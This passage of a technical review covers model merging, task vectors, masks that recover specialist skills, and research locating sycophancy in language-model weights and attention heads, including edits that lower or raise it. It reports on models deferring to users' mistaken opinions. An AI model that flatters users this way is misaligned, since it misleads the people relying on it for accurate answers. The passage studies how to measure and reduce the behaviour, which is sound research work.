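The first term is τ₂'s side effect, and the second is the leading part of the interaction. The forecast works without separating them. Neither term depends only on how much the two vectors overlap.

Zhu and colleagues found a related mismatch. The task vectors formed weak clusters in their model with 1.5 billion weights. In the model with 0.5 billion weights, they found no clusters using the same analysis, yet code still interacted more with safety than with maths.

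### Recovering a task with a mask

A merged model can perform badly without having lost the information from its specialists. Wang and colleagues added up ordinary task vectors and then built a mask for each task, which keeps the summed change at some weights and deletes it at the rest. If S is the sum of all the vectors, the mask for task t keeps a weight's change when

|τₜ| ≥ λₜ·|S − τₜ|

The left side is the size of the task's own change, and the right side is the size of the other tasks' combined change, multiplied by λₜ, a constant tuned for each task. For example, if two tasks change a weight by +0.5 and −0.2, the sum is +0.3. With λₜ = 1, task 1's mask keeps the +0.3 and task 2's mask removes it.

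| Smallest CLIP model | Base | Merged | Merged, then masked | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tasks | 48.4% | 70.8% | 92.6% | 92.8% |
| 20 tasks | 56.1% | 60.6% | 90.6% | 91.3% |

With twenty tasks, the merged model was barely better than the base model, but the masks restored almost all of the accuracy of the individual fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues conclude that merging preserves the information for each task, but the other tasks' changes prevent the model from using it.

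However, each mask is built from the task's own vector, so the mask itself carries information about the task. With λₜ = 1, it keeps a summed change only if that change has the same sign as the task's own change and is at most twice as large. Such a mask would select useful changes even from noise. Suppose eight task vectors have independent changes drawn from the same bell curve. The masked sum then has a cosine of 0.58 with the original task vector. If we replace the sum with random noise of the same size and build the mask in the same way, the cosine is still 0.50, although the noise never contained the task.

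Real task vectors may have more very large changes than a normal distribution would produce, which would make the true sum easier to recover. A better control would be to build each task's mask from a merge that excludes that task, then measure how much accuracy the mask appears to recover.

The experiment with separate weights avoids this problem. Its masks are random groups of weights that Wang and colleagues chose before training, so they contain no information about the tasks. Applying a mask with a scaling coefficient of 1 recovers the corresponding specialist exactly. The merge therefore kept everything its specialists had learned, even though its normalised accuracy was only 76.6%.

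Wang and colleagues also used the masks to improve ordinary merging. They kept only the changes that at least two tasks' masks had selected, which meant deleting those that mattered to only one task. Accuracy on the eight tasks rose from 70.8% to 75.0%, when it should have fallen sharply if each skill depended mainly on weights of its own.

### Small regions that carry a skill

He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Localize-and-Stitch*, looked for the smallest part of a task vector that preserves most of the specialist's performance. They trained a mask for each specialist to minimise the task's loss while selecting as few weights as possible. Across twelve language tasks on RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, masks covering 1% of the weights recovered about 99% of the specialists' performance. Adding the selected changes from all the specialists to the base model, and averaging them where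 they overlapped, gave an average score of 75.9. Task arithmetic with a tuned coefficient scored 67.5, and the individual specialists averaged 81.1.

For most pairs of tasks, the two regions shared less than 5% of their combined weights. This overlap is small, but two random regions, each with 1% of the model's weights, would share only about 0.5% by the same measure. The largest overlaps, above 10%, were among four sentiment tasks, whose changes to the shared weights pointed in almost exactly the same direction.

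He and colleagues also report that when they merged models fine-tuned for two tests of how sentences relate to each other, performance fell as the regions grew and overlapped more. But larger regions also contain more changes to the base model, so overlap may not have caused the drop.

The 1% region is enough to produce the skill, but other regions might be too. A random selection of the changes can also work, as DARE showed with 10% of them. Choosing the mask is a form of training, since it uses labelled examples to decide which changes to apply to the model. Another run might find a different region that works as well, so the overlap between two masks can't establish that the network stores the skills separately.

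### One matrix for sycophancy

Noël's *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* reports that one disposition, sycophancy, can often be traced to a single MLP matrix. In ten of the eleven instruction-tuned models tested, which had 1 to 14 billion weights, the strongest singular direction of one such matrix controlled how often the model deferred to a user's mistaken opinion. A companion paper, Noël's *Belief Without Justification*, reports that weakening this direction lowered sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points, while strengthening it raised sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral inputs.

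The eleventh model, Mistral-7B-v0.3, spread the behaviour over many directions, and the edit failed, as Noël had predicted from the model's weights. Strong edits also damaged other abilities. But on one small Gemma model, an edit both reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning.

Sycophancy was measured with forced choices, so it is important to check accuracy too. On a two-option question, a badly damaged model that guesses will still choose the sycophantic answer half the time. A fall from 90% to 50% could therefore mean either that the model stopped being sycophantic or that it stopped working. A fall of 77 points is too large for guessing to explain.

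Other researchers have located sycophancy elsewhere. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, steered it most effectively through a small set of attention heads in the middle layers. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) selected about 3% of the units in sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many separate features. Those units were spread over several layers of two Gemma models.

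These findings can all be correct. If a network computes a behaviour in three steps, with output a·b·c·x, setting any one of the weights a, b or c to zero removes the behaviour. Each experiment can therefore control the behaviour through one step, even though the behaviour also depends on the others.

### Switching on what the base model already has

A task vector shows which weights fine-tuning changed, but the behaviour may also depend on many weights that fine-tuning didn't change. Suppose a base model uses a million weights to compute a feature s(x), then multiplies it by a weight k, which is zero. Fine-tuning sets k to 1. The task vector has one non-zero entry, and deleting that entry removes the behaviour. Yet the million other weights perform nearly all the computation, and the same task vector would do nothing in a base model that couldn't compute s(x).

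Some specialists come close to this picture. The T0 specialists in the TIES experiments kept all their original weights and learned only multipliers for the activations, so they must have relied heavily on what the base model could already compute. He and colleagues report that the regions their masks selected are concentrated in the layer-normalisation weights, which rescale and shift activations. These weights make up less than 1% of the network, so the finding must mean that the masks selected an unusually large share of them.

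Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found similar evidence for sycophancy. Pandey ranked attention heads by how differently they responded to true and false statements, then by how differently they responded to users with right and wrong opinions. Across twelve models, a median of 67% of the top heads appeared in both rankings. In a small, untuned Qwen2.5 base model, 7 of the top 15 heads already appeared in both, about ten times as many as expected by chance.

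Later training changed the behaviour much more than it changed this overlap. Between Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, both with 70 billion weights, sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, while the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. When Pandey trained a Mistral model against sycophancy, the rate fell from 28% to 2%, but a probe trained to detect sycophancy from the model's activations still detected false statements about as well as before.

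*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar et al., 2026) traced two kinds of sycophancy through 13 versions of models from five families. Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. But base models largely kept their answers when a user merely objected, while every version with further training changed its answer more often. A task vector for "sycophancy" could therefore strengthen a tendency from pre-training, add one that appears only after further training, or do both.

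### What a merge can show about several dispositions

Suppose a model merged from a cautious specialist and a flattering one gives a mildly critical review of a business plan. The review alone does not show whether two drives competed inside the model. The base model might have a single setting for how critical to be, which one task vector raises and the other lowers, or it might compute two separate signals and weigh them in a later layer. Either mechanism could produce the same review, and either could produce additive or non-additive effects.

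Comparing the base model, the two specialists and the merged model shows whether the two weight changes have additive effects on particular outputs. The answer also depends on how we measure them. Zhu and colleagues call their own additive prediction "a chosen operationalization" of additivity.

Yao and colleagues illustrate this dependence with two quantities. A model's lead is the log-probability of its own answer minus that of the answer a user suggests. The push is how much the suggestion reduces the lead. In this example, one task vector makes a model more deferential and the other makes it less sure of its answers.

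| Model | Lead before suggestion | Push | Lead after suggestion | Switches answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | 1 | 2 | No |
| More deferential | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Less sure | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| Both | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1 | Yes |

Each vector lowers the final lead by 1.5, and together they lower it by 3, so their effects on the lead add without interacting. If we count switched answers instead, neither vector has any effect alone, but the merged model switches its answer every time because the combined drop crosses a threshold. Judging by that count, it would look as though two harmless dispositions had combined into a new one.

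Noël interprets the single-matrix result as a tension between truthfulness and compliance in the same weights. The edits show that one direction affects how often the model agrees with users, but this could equally be a single control for agreement, with nothing opposing it.

Similar outputs don't show that there is only one disposition either. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations. A classifier given only the text identified the kind 57.8% of the time, while the model's internal states separated the three perfectly from layer 14 onwards. Part of that separation could reflect differences between the situations.

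To show that two drives compete, researchers would first need to find a separate signal for each disposition, using examples where the two don't conflict. They would then need to remove each signal in turn while the model handles a conflict, and see the other disposition get stronger while unrelated abilities stay intact. The removal would have to last through the later layers, because an interaction removed early can reappear. The same effects should appear on new kinds of prompts, since a drive is supposed to operate across situations. To rule out merging as the cause of the conflict, researchers would also need to find the same conflict in a model trained on both dispositions together.

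Pandey has carried out part of this programme. Silencing the shared heads in a 2-billion-weight Gemma model raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual statements went from 69% to 70%. This suggests that a signal marking the user's claim as false had been reducing the model's agreement with users. The accuracy check was less informative for an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model, which scored 50% before and after, no better than guessing.

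The shared heads may not carry the same signal. When users expressed opinions on questions with no factual answer, many of the same heads were involved, but their output pointed in a nearly perpendicular direction. Whether two skills are stored in the same place therefore depends on whether "place" means a head or a direction in its output.

Completing Pandey's test would require weakening a separate signal for agreement and seeing the model correct users more often. Noël's edit may do this, so a useful next experiment would silence the heads and remove Noël's direction in the same model, separately and together. If the heads affect agreement only through that direction, silencing them should make no further difference once it is removed. That result would suggest a single pathway, whereas separate effects would mean that two opposed signals remain possible.
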